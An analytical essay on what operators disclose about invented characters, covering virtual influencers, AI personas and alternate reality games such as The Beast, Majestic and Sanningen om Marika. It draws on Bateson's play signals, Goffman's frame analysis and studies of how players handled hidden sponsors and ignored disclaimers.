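# What virtual influencers and alternate reality games teach about disclosure for AI characters

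## What is there to disclose about a character who does not exist?

Virtual influencers, alternate reality games and chatbots with names and personalities are forms of fiction that use the same channels as real people. Their characters post on Instagram, telephone players, answer messages and recommend products. Audiences can tell from a novel's cover or a play's stage that the characters are made up. An invented person on social media appears in the same feed and format as a reader's cousin, so the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the character and answers for it, has to decide what to tell the reader and when. Disclosure means telling an audience a fact about a character that its appearance or story would otherwise hide.

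Operators were making such decisions long before software could hold a conversation. They face them more often with language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar systems, because one character can now talk privately with any number of strangers at once. Lawmakers have started to make some of these decisions for them. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Union has required since 2 August 2026 that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

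### Four kinds of character

A virtual influencer is an invented person, made with computer graphics or generative AI, who posts on social media and gathers followers as a human creator would. The best-known example is Lil Miquela, whose Instagram account began posting in April 2016. *Virtual influencers* (Audrezet, Koles and colleagues, 2025) assembles a definition from sixteen research papers that also covers animals and objects, and that includes the character's manager, which may be an agency, a brand, a lone creator or an AI system.

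An alternate reality game, or ARG, is a story told in real time through real websites, phone calls, messages and events, with players acting as themselves. The designers steer the characters in response to what players do. The Beast, a murder mystery that promoted the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* in 2001, reached players through websites, emails and voicemail.

A bot persona is an account presented as a person or character, with messages that come, or supposedly come, from software. Horse_ebooks, a Twitter account popular in the early 2010s, fits this definition because many readers thought it was a malfunctioning spam program, although a human artist was writing it.

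An AI character is a named persona that speaks to the public in words generated by a language model. Meta launched 28 in September 2023, including Billie, who had the face of the fashion model Kendall Jenner.

The kinds overlap, and an account can change from one to another. In 2023 the tourism researcher Pierre Benckendorff told Communications of the ACM that people scripted everything most virtual influencers did. By October 2026 Rijo was describing a production process in which a language model may draft the captions and the replies to private messages. An account that switches from human scripting to a language model becomes an AI character as well as a virtual influencer, but followers cannot tell because its face, name and backstory stay the same.

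### Four facts an audience may lack

People who meet such a character may not know that it is invented, that its face or voice is synthetic, who operates it, who pays for it, or whether a human or a program writes its replies.

In a hypothetical case, an account presents Tilda Rask as a retired harbour pilot of sixty-one who posts about walking in bad weather. She does not exist. An image model produces her photographs and a speech program her voice. A raincoat manufacturer owns the account, and an advertising agency runs it. Two of the agency's copywriters answer comments by day, and a language model answers them at night. Suppose the agency discloses only one of these facts.

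| The only disclosure | What a follower may still believe |
|---|---|
| Tilda is a fictional character | An actress poses for the pictures, and a novelist runs the account for pleasure and writes every reply |
| AI generated the pictures and the voice | A real retired pilot illustrates her own walks with AI, takes no money and answers her own messages |
| A raincoat manufacturer pays for the account | Tilda is a real woman with a sponsor, photographed on real walks, who replies in person |
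| Software writes some of the replies | Tilda is a real, unpaid and rather busy woman with an automatic assistant |

None of the beliefs in the right-hand column is foolish. A synthetic picture can have a real person behind it. The clothing chain H&M said in March 2025 that thirty models had agreed to let it create AI "digital twins" of them. Conversely, a live actor in an ARG may show a real face while playing someone who does not exist. Many real people also have sponsors or use automatic replies.

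Real audiences may also discover only part of the truth about a character. Jean Philanthrope, a moustachioed man in tweed who shadowboxes at Paris road junctions, first appeared in a video on 17 September 2026 and drew six million views within four days, according to Fortin (2026) in *Influenceurs IA*. Many commenters worked out that he was AI-generated, as LADbible's *Dark truth behind mysterious influencer Jean Phil who's exploded all over internet* (2026) reported, but that did not tell them who had made him or why. The character had links to a meme coin, a cryptocurrency based on a recognisable figure, with a price that is supposed to rise as the figure gets more attention. LADbible treated the idea that someone had invented him to sell the coin as speculation, but a few days later Toggweiler (2026), in *Das Phänomen Jean Philanthrope ist Abzocke*, stated it as fact. Not knowing why he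 was made does no harm to viewers who only watch the videos, but those who buy the coin need that information more than any other fact about him.

Mistaking a character for a human poses a particular problem when the character is selling something, such as a coat it has never worn. In *Dark Partners*, the legal scholar Jacopo Ciani Sciolla argues that people rely more on recommendations from individuals whose views resemble theirs, and that someone who wrongly thinks a human is speaking may stop examining the message as persuasion. But the paper also cites research in which people apply ordinary social rules to virtual influencers even though they know the influencers are not human. If that is right, a follower can know that a character is not human and still respond much as before, so an operator cannot assume that one line in a profile has put everybody on guard.

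### Timing, place and voice

An operator can disclose a fact before the first contact, during it, on request or afterwards. A notice beforehand protects people best but spoils any surprise. A reveal at the end preserves the surprise, but by then people may have bought or confided things without knowing the fact. Disclosure on request means giving a true answer when someone asks a question such as "are you human?" because they want to know, and not as part of the fiction. It helps only people who already suspect something.

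The disclosure can appear on the account, on a single post, in the conversation or in the terms of use. An account label identifies what the profile is, while a content label identifies how someone made one post. As of October 2026, Rijo notes, Instagram asks operators to switch on an "AI-generated profile" setting, while TikTok asks for a label on each realistic AI-generated post. The two labels reach different people. Someone who receives a forwarded clip of Tilda never opens her profile, and Ciani Sciolla cites earlier TikTok guidelines under which the disclosure for synthetic scenes was supposed to appear in the video, not just in the influencer's bio. Someone chatting with her sees neither the profile nor the posts. Small print is weaker still. In August 2025 *Vogue* carried an advertisement for the fashion brand Guess that disclosed only in small print that its model was AI-generated.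 Terms of use are the weakest place for a disclosure, because few people open them.

The remaining choice is whether to make the disclosure in the character's voice. Tilda might write, "I came off a hard disk in March and I still hate drizzle." That is an in-character disclosure, an admission made inside the story. A pinned note in which the raincoat company names itself and explains who writes the replies is an out-of-character disclosure, and Tilda could give one too by dropping the role. An in-character disclosure keeps the story whole, but the reader has to guess whether the admission is also fiction. Lil Miquela's profile line, "19-year-old Robot living in L.A.", is accurate in implying that there is no human girl, but there is no robot either, since a human team made the images and wrote the words.

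### The signal that this is play

Fiction is full of false statements, but people do not call novelists liars for making them. The usual explanation goes back to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's 1955 essay on play and fantasy, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). In January 1952, Bateson watched two young monkeys playing at the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco. Their movements resembled those of a fight but were not quite the same. Bateson could tell that they were not fighting, and the monkeys apparently could too. He concluded that play can occur only among creatures able to exchange signals that carry the message "this is play". He called these signals metacommunicative because they indicate how to take other signals. Stephen Nachmanovitch gives the example of a dog that closes its teeth on your arm while wagging its tail. You do not pull your arm away, because the wagging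 shows that the dog is playing.

Bateson wrote that a playful nip stands for a bite, but not for the attack that a bite would stand for. In the same way, a character's post saying "I got soaked at the lighthouse" refers to a soaking without reporting one, provided that the reader has picked up the signal that the post is fiction. The reader's feelings don't show whether they have. Bateson gave the example of a cinemagoer who feels real terror at a spear flying out of a 3D screen, though there is no spear. Similarly, a follower who grieves over a character's misfortune may know that the character does not exist.

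On Bateson's account, most such signals are implicit. A fiction marker, meaning any sign that a work is invented, can therefore be an impossible date or a pair of long ears as well as a disclaimer or a credit. Guggimon, a cartoon rabbit with 1.3 million Instagram followers, hardly needs a notice that he is made up, but Tilda does, because she has photorealistic skin and a plausible pension. Guggimon's ears don't help an audience answer the other questions, however, of who owns him and what writes his replies.

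Signals of this kind also fail. Bateson gave the example of a peace-making ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which each side gives the other the freedom to strike ceremonial blows. Participants can always mistake those blows for real ones, and then the ceremony turns into a battle. He also noted that some games, such as the hazing of new members of a group, rest on the question "Is this play?" rather than on the assurance that it is. Many characters on social media leave their audience with that question, by design or by neglect. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces*, a 2026 study of comments on influencers' posts, starts from an audience that "knows, infers, or debates" whether the persona is synthetic, and treats all of these as ordinary states for a follower. Some artists delay the signal on purpose. Painters of *trompe l'oeil*, pictures that pass for real objects, get their reward only once the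 viewer has seen through the trick and smiles at the skill.

The sociologist Erving Goffman developed terms for these observations in his book *Frame Analysis* (1974). Eviatar Zerubavel's article *Frame Analysis*, which revisits the book fifty years later, counts Bateson's essay among its precursors. Goffman used "frame" to mean the set of principles by which people understand what is going on. *Review Symposium* (Davis and Gamson, 1975) describes two ways he thought people transform a frame. In a keying, they pattern one activity on another, and the participants see the result as "something quite else". Stage plays, novels and puppet shows are keyings. In a fabrication, some people arrange matters so that others will have "a false belief about what it is that is actually going on". Confidence tricks, practical jokes and many psychology experiments are fabrications. Goffman called the confidence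 tricks exploitative and the other two benign.

The same post can be a keying for one person and a fabrication for another, depending on what each knows. A follower who has read "fictional character" in Tilda's profile is enjoying a story. A bystander, someone drawn into the fiction without having agreed to take part, sees a forwarded clip and worries about an elderly woman alone on a cliff. The distinction also applies separately to each of the four facts. The informed follower knows that Tilda is invented but not that a raincoat company pays for her, and on that point the follower is inside a fabrication. Calling Tilda fictional does not tell the follower about the payment, because her knees and her lighthouse are part of the story but the company's money and the follower's money are not. Bateson's poker players stake real dollars too, but they knew it was a game when they sat down, and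 they accept a loss as part of it.

Goffman also predicted, as Davis and Gamson report, that fabrications are more likely to collapse than keyings, because they depend on one side knowing less than the other. Keyings can still break down by accident, as when a passer-by mistakes the filming of a bank robbery for a real one. But the collapse of a fabrication does more to discredit the people who kept it up. This may not always hold for benign fabrications, since a good practical joke sometimes leaves its victim fonder of the joker.

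### How to tell whether trust survived

A high view count does not show that viewers trust a character, though operators asked about trust will often cite one. LADbible put a single Jean Philanthrope video at 35.7 million views. In the comments, one follower wrote "Unfollow, I just realized that your AI" and complained of having been "bamboozled", while someone else was still pleading for the man to be real. A reporter picked out these few remarks, so they cannot show how common either feeling was.

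Four questions come closer:

- What did people believe, at the time and later?
- Did they feel cheated when they learned the facts?
- Did they stay?
- Could they still protect their interests, for instance by discounting an advertisement or keeping their savings out of a coin?

Belief has to come first, because feelings and loyalty mean little without it. If nobody ever finds out that Tilda is an advertisement, nobody feels cheated and nobody leaves, so a flawless deception would score perfectly on both. Loyalty is also a rough measure because people keep following accounts they distrust if they find them funny. Resentment is a rough measure too, since a mild reaction may mean only that people had not expected much. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, summarised by Audrezet and colleagues, consumers forgave a virtual influencer's service failure more readily than a human's, because they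 thought the virtual one had less of a mind and was therefore less responsible. The last question is the hardest to answer from outside, and there can be harm even when the other answers look good. For example, a contented follower who knows that Tilda is invented may never have learned whose coats she recommends.

Clicks and sales can change independently of all four. Virtual influencers often strike people as less trustworthy than human ones, yet four studies by Kobuszewski Volles and colleagues, also summarized by Audrezet and colleagues, found that their perceived uniqueness can make up for this and produce good results for the advertiser. Belanche and colleagues found no significant overall difference in people's intention to follow recommendations from human and virtual influencers. Ciani Sciolla warns that revealing a character's virtual nature can make people more suspicious of attempts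 to persuade them and less inclined to buy, which gives operators a reason not to disclose it. But if sales of raincoats fall after Tilda's followers learn who pays for her, the likeliest explanation is that they have realized her posts are advertisements.

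## Why did players trust games that denied being games?

Goffman's theory implies that people who see through a fabrication will think worse of whoever kept it up, but The Beast, a 2001 film promotion, looks like an exception. Its makers, a small team at Microsoft, hid their names and their employer, put no disclaimer on any of their websites and flashed "This is not a game" at television viewers. Players learned much of the truth while the game was still running, and they kept playing.

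The game researcher Jane McGonigal argued in *A Real Little Game* (2003) that players had never believed the denial and were only acting as if they did. Christy Dena's *Why ARGs Aren't Hoaxes* (2007) emphasized how players, in what they told one another, restored the signs of fiction that designers had removed. The two explanations fit together well, but both draw mostly on designers and on people who liked the game enough to join a forum about it. They therefore explain why fans were happy better than they show that nobody was fooled.

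### How The Beast worked

Players could enter the story in three ways, two of them through a trailer that a fan site posted on 9 April 2001. *2001*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, reports that the trailer's credits listed Jeanine Salla as "sentient machine therapist". Two days later, somebody using the alias ClaviusBase emailed the film site Aint It Cool News and urged fans to google her. The search led to websites that seemed to come from a future full of robots, including those of a university with satellite campuses on the moon and an online magazine about sentient houses.

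The second entrance was a ten-digit phone number, encoded by notches in the ten characters of "SUMMER 2001" in the trailer. Callers heard a recording of a woman who addressed them as "my child" and invited them to write to her. Someone guessed that her email address began with "mother", and the reply led further into the game. The third entrance was a promotional poster sent to technology and entertainment media, with a coded message that a man named Evan Chan had been murdered and that Jeanine was the key.

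After that, players could encounter the story almost anywhere. McGonigal mentions calls to their homes, faxes to their workplaces, parcels in the post and clues in national television commercials. Players used this material to work out who had killed Chan in the twenty-second century. The investigation grew into a dispute over equal rights for AIs, which players settled by vote in late July.

The makers rewrote the story as people played it. They had scheduled three months of puzzles, and the Cloudmakers, the largest group of players, solved them on the first day. When players noticed that the makers had used one stock photograph for two characters, the next update explained the mistake away by introducing the "step-self", a robot double that stays at home while its owner travels. When Loki, a rogue AI that fed on nightmares, began wrecking other sites in the story, hundreds of Cloudmakers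 filled a database with their own bad dreams as bait. The makers then built Loki's last nightmare from phrases in the database. Players had regular proof that somebody was reading what they wrote and answering with care, which is probably one reason they trusted people whose names they did not know.

Elan Lee, the lead designer, described the team's approach in a 2002 talk that Dena quotes. It came down to three rules:

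- "Don't tell anyone." The team kept the project from colleagues, family, friends and the press, so that players would feel that the discovery belonged to them.
- "Don't define a game space." The story was not confined to the computer or to any other single medium. Dena adds that this made it more lifelike, because earlier fictional worlds had each existed in one medium while real life exists in all of them.
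- "Don't build a game." Lee wanted "a page of real life". The team searched the code of each web page for anything that might identify them, registered the sites under fictitious names with working email addresses, gave each site its own look, and took phone numbers in the area codes where the characters supposedly lived.

When someone asked Warner Bros., the film's studio, about the sites, it replied that it had no official position and had not created them. The denial was narrowly accurate, since Microsoft's team had made them, but the money came from the film's marketing budget.

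### Why it still looked like fiction

Sean Stewart, the lead writer, always laughed when McGonigal asked about players mistaking The Beast for reality. The story was set in 2142 and had killer robots in it. The makers left other signs that it was fiction, such as registering its websites to a family called Ghaepetto, after the woodcarver who makes Pinocchio. The clues appeared in publicity for a science-fiction film, so people who followed them usually started from an advertisement. Players also compared notes in public from the first week, so a newcomer puzzled by the university with a campus on the moon could read how others had interpreted it.

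Unfiction's *the beast*, the player community's own history, confirms that none of the dozens of sites had a disclaimer. But the sites were set in 2142, which made "This is not a game" closer to a dare than a lie. Lee told McGonigal that the team had expected players to fight back and prove the slogan wrong, and was surprised when they joined in the pretence instead. In Bateson's terms, the denial was the nip, and the year 2142 was the wagging tail that showed it was play. The same words would mislead on the profile of Tilda Rask, the imaginary harbour pilot, because nothing else about her contradicts them.

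Like Guggimon's rabbit ears, the robots showed only that somebody had made the story up, not who was running it or who was paying.

### What players did when the illusion broke

Some of McGonigal's colleagues suspected that players could no longer tell the games from reality, and one called such games "schizophrenia machines". McGonigal replied that players perform belief, which means they know the game is not real but act as if it were because this makes it more fun. She compares them with the early cinema audiences who supposedly fled from the Lumière film of an arriving train. Nearly a century after those screenings, the historian Tom Gunning argued that the spectators knew they were watching a film and were enjoying the trick.

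She calls the longing behind the performance the Pinocchio effect. Players wish that a game would turn into real life, or real life into a game, even though they know it will not. The makers wrote the same wish into the story, in which Eliza, an AI character with false memories of having been a girl, dies insisting that she was real.

McGonigal's evidence is how players responded when they could see how the game was run behind the scenes. Within two weeks of the launch, a player called Monkey Stan posted a list of 22 game sites in a public chat room. Players had found only six by following clues. The other 16 came from a WHOIS lookup, a search of the public records of who owns which web address. Lee's team had registered the sites under the same name, so a search on one brought up the rest.

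The players McGonigal quotes were annoyed by the lookup, but not shocked that a single author was behind so many companies, families and universities. One compared the lookup to "reading ahead in a novel", and others began to separate the sites found "in front of the curtain" from those that only the lookup had revealed. They objected to learning the truth too early or by the wrong route. This is strong evidence for performed belief, since nobody who thought the sites were real would worry about spoilers.

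The discovery of Microsoft's role tested players' trust more. The team had needed a real name to register some foreign addresses, and had used that of Doug Zartman, a Microsoft executive. Players traced him to the company. Lee remembered a few hours of alarm on the forum about Bill Gates and mind control before people decided they could live with it and would pretend not to know. One player proposed ignoring the possibility of "an unsavory plan" to sell them software, books and DVDs. The suspicion was reasonable, because Microsoft had joined the project through talks about a series of video games set in the film's world.

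The players really had been deceived about Microsoft's involvement, which a story set in 2142 could not reveal. Most of them seem to have forgiven the concealment quickly, perhaps because they had little at stake. They already knew that the game advertised a film, and they gave it only their time. Their tolerance is poor evidence of how they would have reacted to a hidden sponsor that wanted their savings.

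Lee's team then tried to turn the slip into a puzzle. They opened a Hotmail account in Zartman's name and sent players a message in which he begged them to stop flooding his inbox. The team planned to plant clues in the account, leak hints about the password and wait for players to break in. They monitored the account and saw several players do so, but none of them used what they had found or mentioned it to the others. Lee guessed that they thought they had "accidentally done something real".

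If he was right, players drew a line at a real man's private mail, though these players noticed it only after they had crossed it. McGonigal counts the episode as evidence that players respected the boundary between game and reality. They did, but they put it in the wrong place. They apparently believed a fiction was real, rather than pretending it was, because the makers had presented it as an out-of-character plea. A team that does this makes players less likely to believe it when it steps out of character to ask them to stop, which it may later need to do.

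After a live event, a player followed one of the actors home. Lee thought that the player had done exactly what the game encouraged, and he blamed the team for forgetting that life has "no off switch". The player had not separated the game from real life, so the actor eventually had to drop the role, say that he was an actor and ask the player not to follow him.

The player never told the forum about it. McGonigal reads this silence as a kindness to the other players, whose illusion the story would have damaged, but embarrassment would also explain it. What happened next supports her reading better. The flustered actor had gone home with an object that players in two other cities needed for a password. Instead of waiting for the designers to notice, players repaired the game for them by writing a program that split the guesswork among their computers and found the missing third of the password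 by brute force.

In the last incident, players rang what they took to be a number from the story, and a live man called Mike Royal answered and said he was a security guard. No earlier number had led to a live person, so the callers wondered whether they had disturbed a stranger. Royal was in fact part of the game, and many players later called the conversation their favourite moment in it. McGonigal argues that the most convincing thing in The Beast was the one thing players took to be outside it, which makes sense only if they regarded everything else as obviously invented. The call also shows that players accepted a website or a recording as part of the game but thought a person who answered back was probably real, and they hesitated to play with someone who might not have agreed to it.

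### Players as the missing disclaimer

Dena defines a hoax as an attempt to deceive someone by presenting something false as real. Lee's rules resemble instructions for a hoax, but Dena replies that hardly anyone comes across an ARG by chance. Dena guesses that about 97 per cent of visits come from people who follow a link from a player or a journalist, or who search for the game. By the time these visitors reach the fake company's home page, they have usually read a post that treats it as part of a game.

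Experienced players can also check whether a site belongs to a game by looking up when and in whose name its address was registered, how far back its archive goes, and which other sites link to it. They keep discussion about the game separate from play. The designer Dave Szulborski made this a rule, under which players do not question the reality of the game on its own sites or in front of its characters. They use the forum to discuss what is going on, and everyone there speaks as themselves. Dena concludes that ARGs "do not deceive, they delegate". The story contains no disclaimers, but players can find a very thorough one on the forum.

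This is a good description of how a fan arrived, but Dena goes too far in saying that players' skills leave "no chance of a hoax". The figure of 97 per cent is a guess, with a question mark after it in the original. Even if it were right, and held for people as well as visits, 30,000 people in an audience of a million would have come without a guide. The argument hardly applies to a television viewer who happens upon a fiction such as the Swedish *Sanningen om Marika*, or to the hotel worker whom players of an urban adventure called the Go Game took for an actor.

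It also assumes that the forum itself contains no fiction. The Cloudmakers cared about this from the start. Unfiction's *Gaming the Game* describes how someone called celia appeared in a chat room some of them used on 12 April 2001, the day after the group formed. She talked strangely and often quoted things that fitted the story's themes, so players believed she was a character. When they learned she wasn't, some reviled her as a troll and a hoaxer. She had done much the same as the game's makers, but she lacked their standing and did it in a room where players were trying to work out what was real.

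When the makers finally revealed themselves, in their farewell email of 24 July, they said they had read the discussion groups closely but had never posted there about the story or the puzzles. They were proud of this and told the players, "Everything you got, you earned." The fake plea from Zartman is somewhat inconsistent with that claim. Still, a player who asked other players for help could generally count on an honest answer.

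Some later productions have removed that protection. *Dangerous Games*, a paper by a designer of commercial ARGs, describes a 2019 project called *Dared My Best Friend*. Its producers hired actors to run the social media profiles of fictional people, who talked with players as if they were also real people caught up in the excitement. A player in such a game who turns to other players for help may be asking one of the operator's employees. The paper argues that disinformation campaigns could use the same methods with slight changes. Adrian Hon, another ARG designer, told its author that he saw a "family resemblance" between ARGs and such campaigns but doubted that one had inspired the other. The resemblance is enough for Dena's argument, because players cannot restore the markers of fiction if they cannot tell who the players are.

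Players who know they are in a game can still be wrong about where it stops. The game designer Reed Berkowitz recalls sending players into a basement to find an easy clue. Three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow pointing at a blank wall. The players decided that this was the puzzle and were ready to take crowbars to the wall when the organisers stepped in. Only the people who had designed the game could correct them.

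### How far the evidence goes

The domain lookup and the call to Mike Royal are McGonigal's best evidence, because for both she can quote what players wrote. For the mailbox and the actor, she has to interpret silences that Lee reported. Performed belief is hard to test even with quotations, since a person who believes and a person who pretends well may post the same message. One player wrote that the slogan had caused concern, and described growing "more uneasy" the more the group learned about the fictional world. McGonigal treats remarks like these as part of the act. She may be right, but the remarks alone don't show whether the players were pretending.

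Her sample is a bigger problem. She credits The Beast with more than a million players, but she explains in a footnote that "the players" mainly means the Cloudmakers, a group of nearly 8,000. They were less than one per cent of the audience and the least likely to stay fooled. People who took a site for the real thing and closed the browser, or who learned about Microsoft and left in disgust, wrote nothing for her to quote. Her other main sources, Lee and Stewart, had made the game.

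McGonigal also worked in the field. She had been writing missions for the Go Game since January 2002, and she later designed games at 42 Entertainment, the company that The Beast's core team founded. This work gave her access that an outsider would not have had, and a reason to defend the field. She did become more cautious. In *Avant-Gaming*, an interview with the writer Scott Rettberg some years later, she said that she was less keen than before on "dark play", in which some people do not know that a game is going on, and now preferred "transparent play", which onlookers can quickly understand and join.

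Stephanie Janes later studied film promotions from outside the industry in her doctoral thesis, *Players and Puppetmasters* (2015). She interviewed designers, surveyed players and analysed forum discussions of The Beast and two later games. She found that the designers' relationship with players rested on perceived mutual trust and respect, while designers kept more distance from the film companies that hired them. But she found her players through fan communities, including the Cloudmakers' own group, so people who had left in annoyance are largely missing from this study too.

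Players who stayed could remain fond of the game for years. A former Cloudmaker who writes as quixado recalled twenty-five years later how players would sit up until four in the morning working on clues. Two fellow players came to quixado's wedding, and a poster with the players' screen names still hangs on the wall. The game could also do harm. Andrea Phillips, another player, wrote a "recovery guide" for people who finished the game and found they had wrecked a relationship or lost a job. She was partly joking, but a disclaimer wouldn't have helped these people, because they already knew they were playing a game.

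### September 2001

Quixado and some other Cloudmakers were invited to meet the makers at Microsoft and were due to fly there on 13 September 2001, but the trip never took place. When the attacks of 11 September happened, a second large ARG, Electronic Arts' Majestic, was partway through its run. It was a thriller about a government conspiracy in which characters contacted players by telephone, fax, email and instant message.

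Majestic was in some ways much more open than The Beast. Subscribers signed up with a named company and gave it the numbers and addresses where they would accept messages. According to The Obscuritory's *Majestic*, a history compiled from press reports and players' memories, they could block contact at certain hours and turn on warnings for family and colleagues that incoming messages were not real. A player's comment below the article suggests why someone might want the warnings. His girlfriend had heard a death threat that the game left by phone, and he spent hours persuading her that nobody wanted him dead.

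Yet the story opened with a false statement in the operator's own name. Electronic Arts emailed players to say it was suspending the game because of a fire at the studio that had developed it. The fire, the studio and the suspension were all fictional. On 11 September, the company actually suspended the game. The next day, Game Developer's *EA Suspends Majestic In Light Of Terrorist Attack* (2001) quoted a spokesman, Jeff Brown, as saying that some people might find elements of it objectionable.

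Electronic Arts restarted the game more carefully than it had launched it. When play resumed after a week, the company asked registered players to opt in again when they felt ready, according to Game Developer's *Majestic is Back On-Line* (2001). All of them had already agreed to receive alarming messages and knew the conspiracy was fictional, but the company evidently thought that consent given in the summer did not cover the same phone call in late September.

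Players did not return in large numbers. Game Developer's *Majestic Now Available on CD* (2001) put the active audience at about 13,500 late that month, compared with 40,000 who had registered before the launch. The Obscuritory gives a steeper fall, from about 70,000 to around 10,000, and dates the closure to 30 April 2002. Neither set of figures clearly shows a loss of trust. The Obscuritory also blames the slow pace, the poor writing and the publisher's shift of resources to other games, and people may have lost their appetite for stories about sinister governments.

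The Cloudmakers had no game to suspend, because The Beast had ended seven weeks before the attacks and its makers had said goodbye. But they still had a forum full of practised researchers who were used to solving things together. Anamary describes their response in *‘This Is Not a Game’*, a university class summary of another McGonigal paper. By the end of the day, members had started threads such as "The Darkest Puzzle", which asked the crowd to help solve the attacks. Many wrote that the game had shaped how they saw the events and had given them the skills to investigate. The moderators replied that it was dangerous to connect real life to a game, and stopped the effort.

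McGonigal says that players in such cases borrow the form of a game because it gives people a structure and a reason to act together, and that they do not mistake the real problem for a game. That seems a fair account of the Cloudmakers, who knew that the attacks were real. But they needed to do more than tell fact from fiction. In The Beast, an odd detail was worth pursuing because somebody might have planted it, and a puzzle had an answer because somebody had written one. Neither is guaranteed in a real crime, and amateurs who forget this can do serious harm. Anamary draws a comparison with the Reddit users who tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers and accused innocent people.

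Even a clear ending doesn't always stop players from looking for puzzles. According to Anamary's summary, a similar mystery called Push had a final solution, but many players found it unsatisfying and took that as a sign that the game was still going on. One player of The Beast expected to be looking for "patterns and riddles in my daily life" for months afterwards.

Ten years after the September 11 attacks, somebody made a game about them called The Darkest Puzzle. Early players received discs with screenshots of people discussing, in 2001, whether it would be right to make such a game. Tubefilter (2011) noted that one of the articles the game linked to was a real ABC News story, so players again had to work out for themselves which parts were fictional.

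## What happened when people missed the disclaimer or never agreed to play?

The Beast was set in 2142, which made it clear that the story was fiction. *Sanningen om Marika* ("The Truth About Marika"), an ARG that Swedish public television built around a drama series in 2007, was set in Sweden that autumn and concerned a missing woman. Its makers put explicit disclaimers on many of their websites, which the makers of The Beast never did, but many players still believed the story.

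In *On the Edge of Reality*, Waern and Denward (2009) contrast these players with McGonigal's theory that players only perform belief. They point out that the theory assumes a game creates a fiction nobody could mistake for fact.

### A drama and the "truth" behind it

The broadcaster, SVT, produced the drama and commissioned the game from a small company called P. The drama ran on five Sundays in October and November. The game told a second story, which its makers presented as the real events behind the drama. In it, a woman called Adrijanna was searching for her childhood friend Maria, and SVT had supposedly contacted her while researching a series about missing people. From July, an actress playing Adrijanna toured Sweden, telling people that the coming series drew on her life and that Maria really had disappeared. People could sign up on a website called Conspirare to help her.

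Waern and Denward call this second layer "fictionalised reality". It seemed truer than the drama, and the makers used real facts about the production in it wherever they could. A viewer who believed the series was fiction and Adrijanna's search was real had noticed an actual difference between the two, but the makers had invented both.

After each episode, SVT showed a studio debate about the affair. The television guide listed the debate as live, although SVT had recorded it the day before, and the producers added fake phone calls and a running banner of fake text messages from viewers. They recruited people to "play themselves" in professional roles, such as a psychologist, a forensic dentist and a police spokesperson. The programme also showed photographs and videos that players had made while looking for Maria. Kerberos, the story's sinister security company, had guards who drove around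 in a white van and a several-year-old website left over from earlier games.

SVT broadcast no disclaimer with the debate. On the Conspirare website, a pop-up window said that the site was "part of a fictional creation" and that the only rule was to "pretend that it is real". Visitors were asked to click OK to show that they had understood. The window appeared on their first two visits and again after a period of absence. Players accepted similar wording when they signed up. Sceptical viewers also exposed the game several times on the forums with convincing proof, but people who only watched television saw neither the warnings nor the forum posts.

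### How many people believed it

Waern and Denward put a survey on the SVT site four days before the game ended and on Conspirare on its last day. It drew 385 responses. One question asked how people had perceived the production:

| How respondents took it | Share |
|---|---|
| Believed it was real | 30% |
| Did not believe it was real | 29% |
| Pretended to believe it | 24% |
| Drew no line between truth and fiction | 17% |

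The designers would have preferred everyone to pretend, but pretending came third.

The 30 per cent is 77 people, so only about 257 of the 385 respondents can have answered this question. Respondents also chose to take part, by following a link on one of the production's own websites. Waern and Denward consider them fairly representative of active participants, since about 400 people were active on Conspirare and 70 per cent of respondents visited it at least weekly. The survey can't show what share of the television audience, which had seen the fewest warnings, was fooled.

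The answer "I thought that it was real" also covers different experiences. Several people believed the debate was real until they looked it up online, where one of them saw the pop-up disclaimer. Others found out only on the last day. A few may have been playing along when they answered, because the survey appeared on sites whose one rule was to pretend.

Pretence can't explain every response, though. One respondent asked whether the makers would compensate people who had spent time and money trying to find Maria. Another wrote "BLOODY DISGUSTING LIARS". Some found it especially bad that a public service channel had misled them. Even some sincere believers enjoyed themselves, and the production won an international Emmy for best interactive television service in March 2008, but neither the enthusiasm nor the award shows that it kept people's trust.

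### One rule, four readings

The researchers then emailed 100 respondents to ask how they had understood the instruction to pretend, and 20 replied. The largest group took it as a rule of the game, and so as a sign that it was all fiction. Many of them had experience of live action role-playing, or larp, in which players act out characters in person. Most of the group found the rule reassuring.

A fairly large group read the pop-up as just another disclaimer and thought SVT was trying to escape responsibility. The wording encouraged this, because it mixed the statement that Conspirare was fictional with warnings that visitors participated at their own risk and that opinions on the site might not be SVT's. People who have clicked through many such notices have learned to treat them as a legal formality.

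Others missed the message. The rest saw both the rule and the disclaimers but rejected them. One described past experience with unreliable people in authority, and felt very bad until it became clear that the story was fiction. Another still believed that part of it was true. Waern and Denward attribute these reactions mainly to the political content. A story in which powerful organisations hide a disappearance gives its audience a reason to distrust official denials, and a disclaimer from the broadcaster looks like an official denial.

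Twenty replies can show that these readings existed, but not how common they were. Most people who hated the production didn't leave an email address, so the angriest readings are probably missing.

### Why players trusted the crowd over the pop-up

In Dena's account of ARGs, a newcomer who wonders whether a site is real can find out from other players. On Conspirare the moderators prevented this. They enforced the rule of pretending in the forum and chat as well as in the story, and deleted or suppressed most discussion of the game as a game. One participant looked up the Kerberos van's registration number and found that the van belonged to P. A moderator removed what he called "boring dead-end information" and locked the thread.

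When someone asked about the pop-up, a moderator said that Conspirare had moved to SVT's server to cope with the traffic and that SVT had then forced it to add a disclaimer, and told them to "disregard it". An experienced player could recognise both replies as hints to stop looking behind the scenes, but a newcomer had no reason to read them that way. The newcomer was left with an out-of-character warning from the operator and an in-character denial of it from someone who also worked for the production.

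Waern and Denward think some people believed the community over the warning. The warning was dry and impersonal, while the forum was full of people reporting on events and responding with feeling to Adrijanna's blog. Those people were already pretending, so a newcomer could conclude, without anyone deliberately lying to them, that hundreds of sensible adults thought Maria was missing.

The rule came from two earlier games in the Prosopopeia series, where it had worked well with a few recruited participants. Players in a closed larp learn in advance what they are joining, so they can stay in character without misleading one another, but people arrive at a public website every day without that preparation. Waern and Denward mainly blame the lack of an organised forum outside the fiction, since the people who ignored the disclaimers would probably have believed other players who spoke out of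 character.

The confusion also spoiled the game for people who had understood it. One player regretted how much energy went into arguing about whether it was real, and conflicts broke out between players and newcomers. Less active participants sometimes stayed away because they couldn't tell what they would be joining. An experienced larper complained that the lack of boundaries made it hard to step back and reflect on the experience, which the production wanted people to do. The researchers thought that the players who got the most from the game, and felt it had given them confidence to act in the real world, were those who knew the main story was invented.

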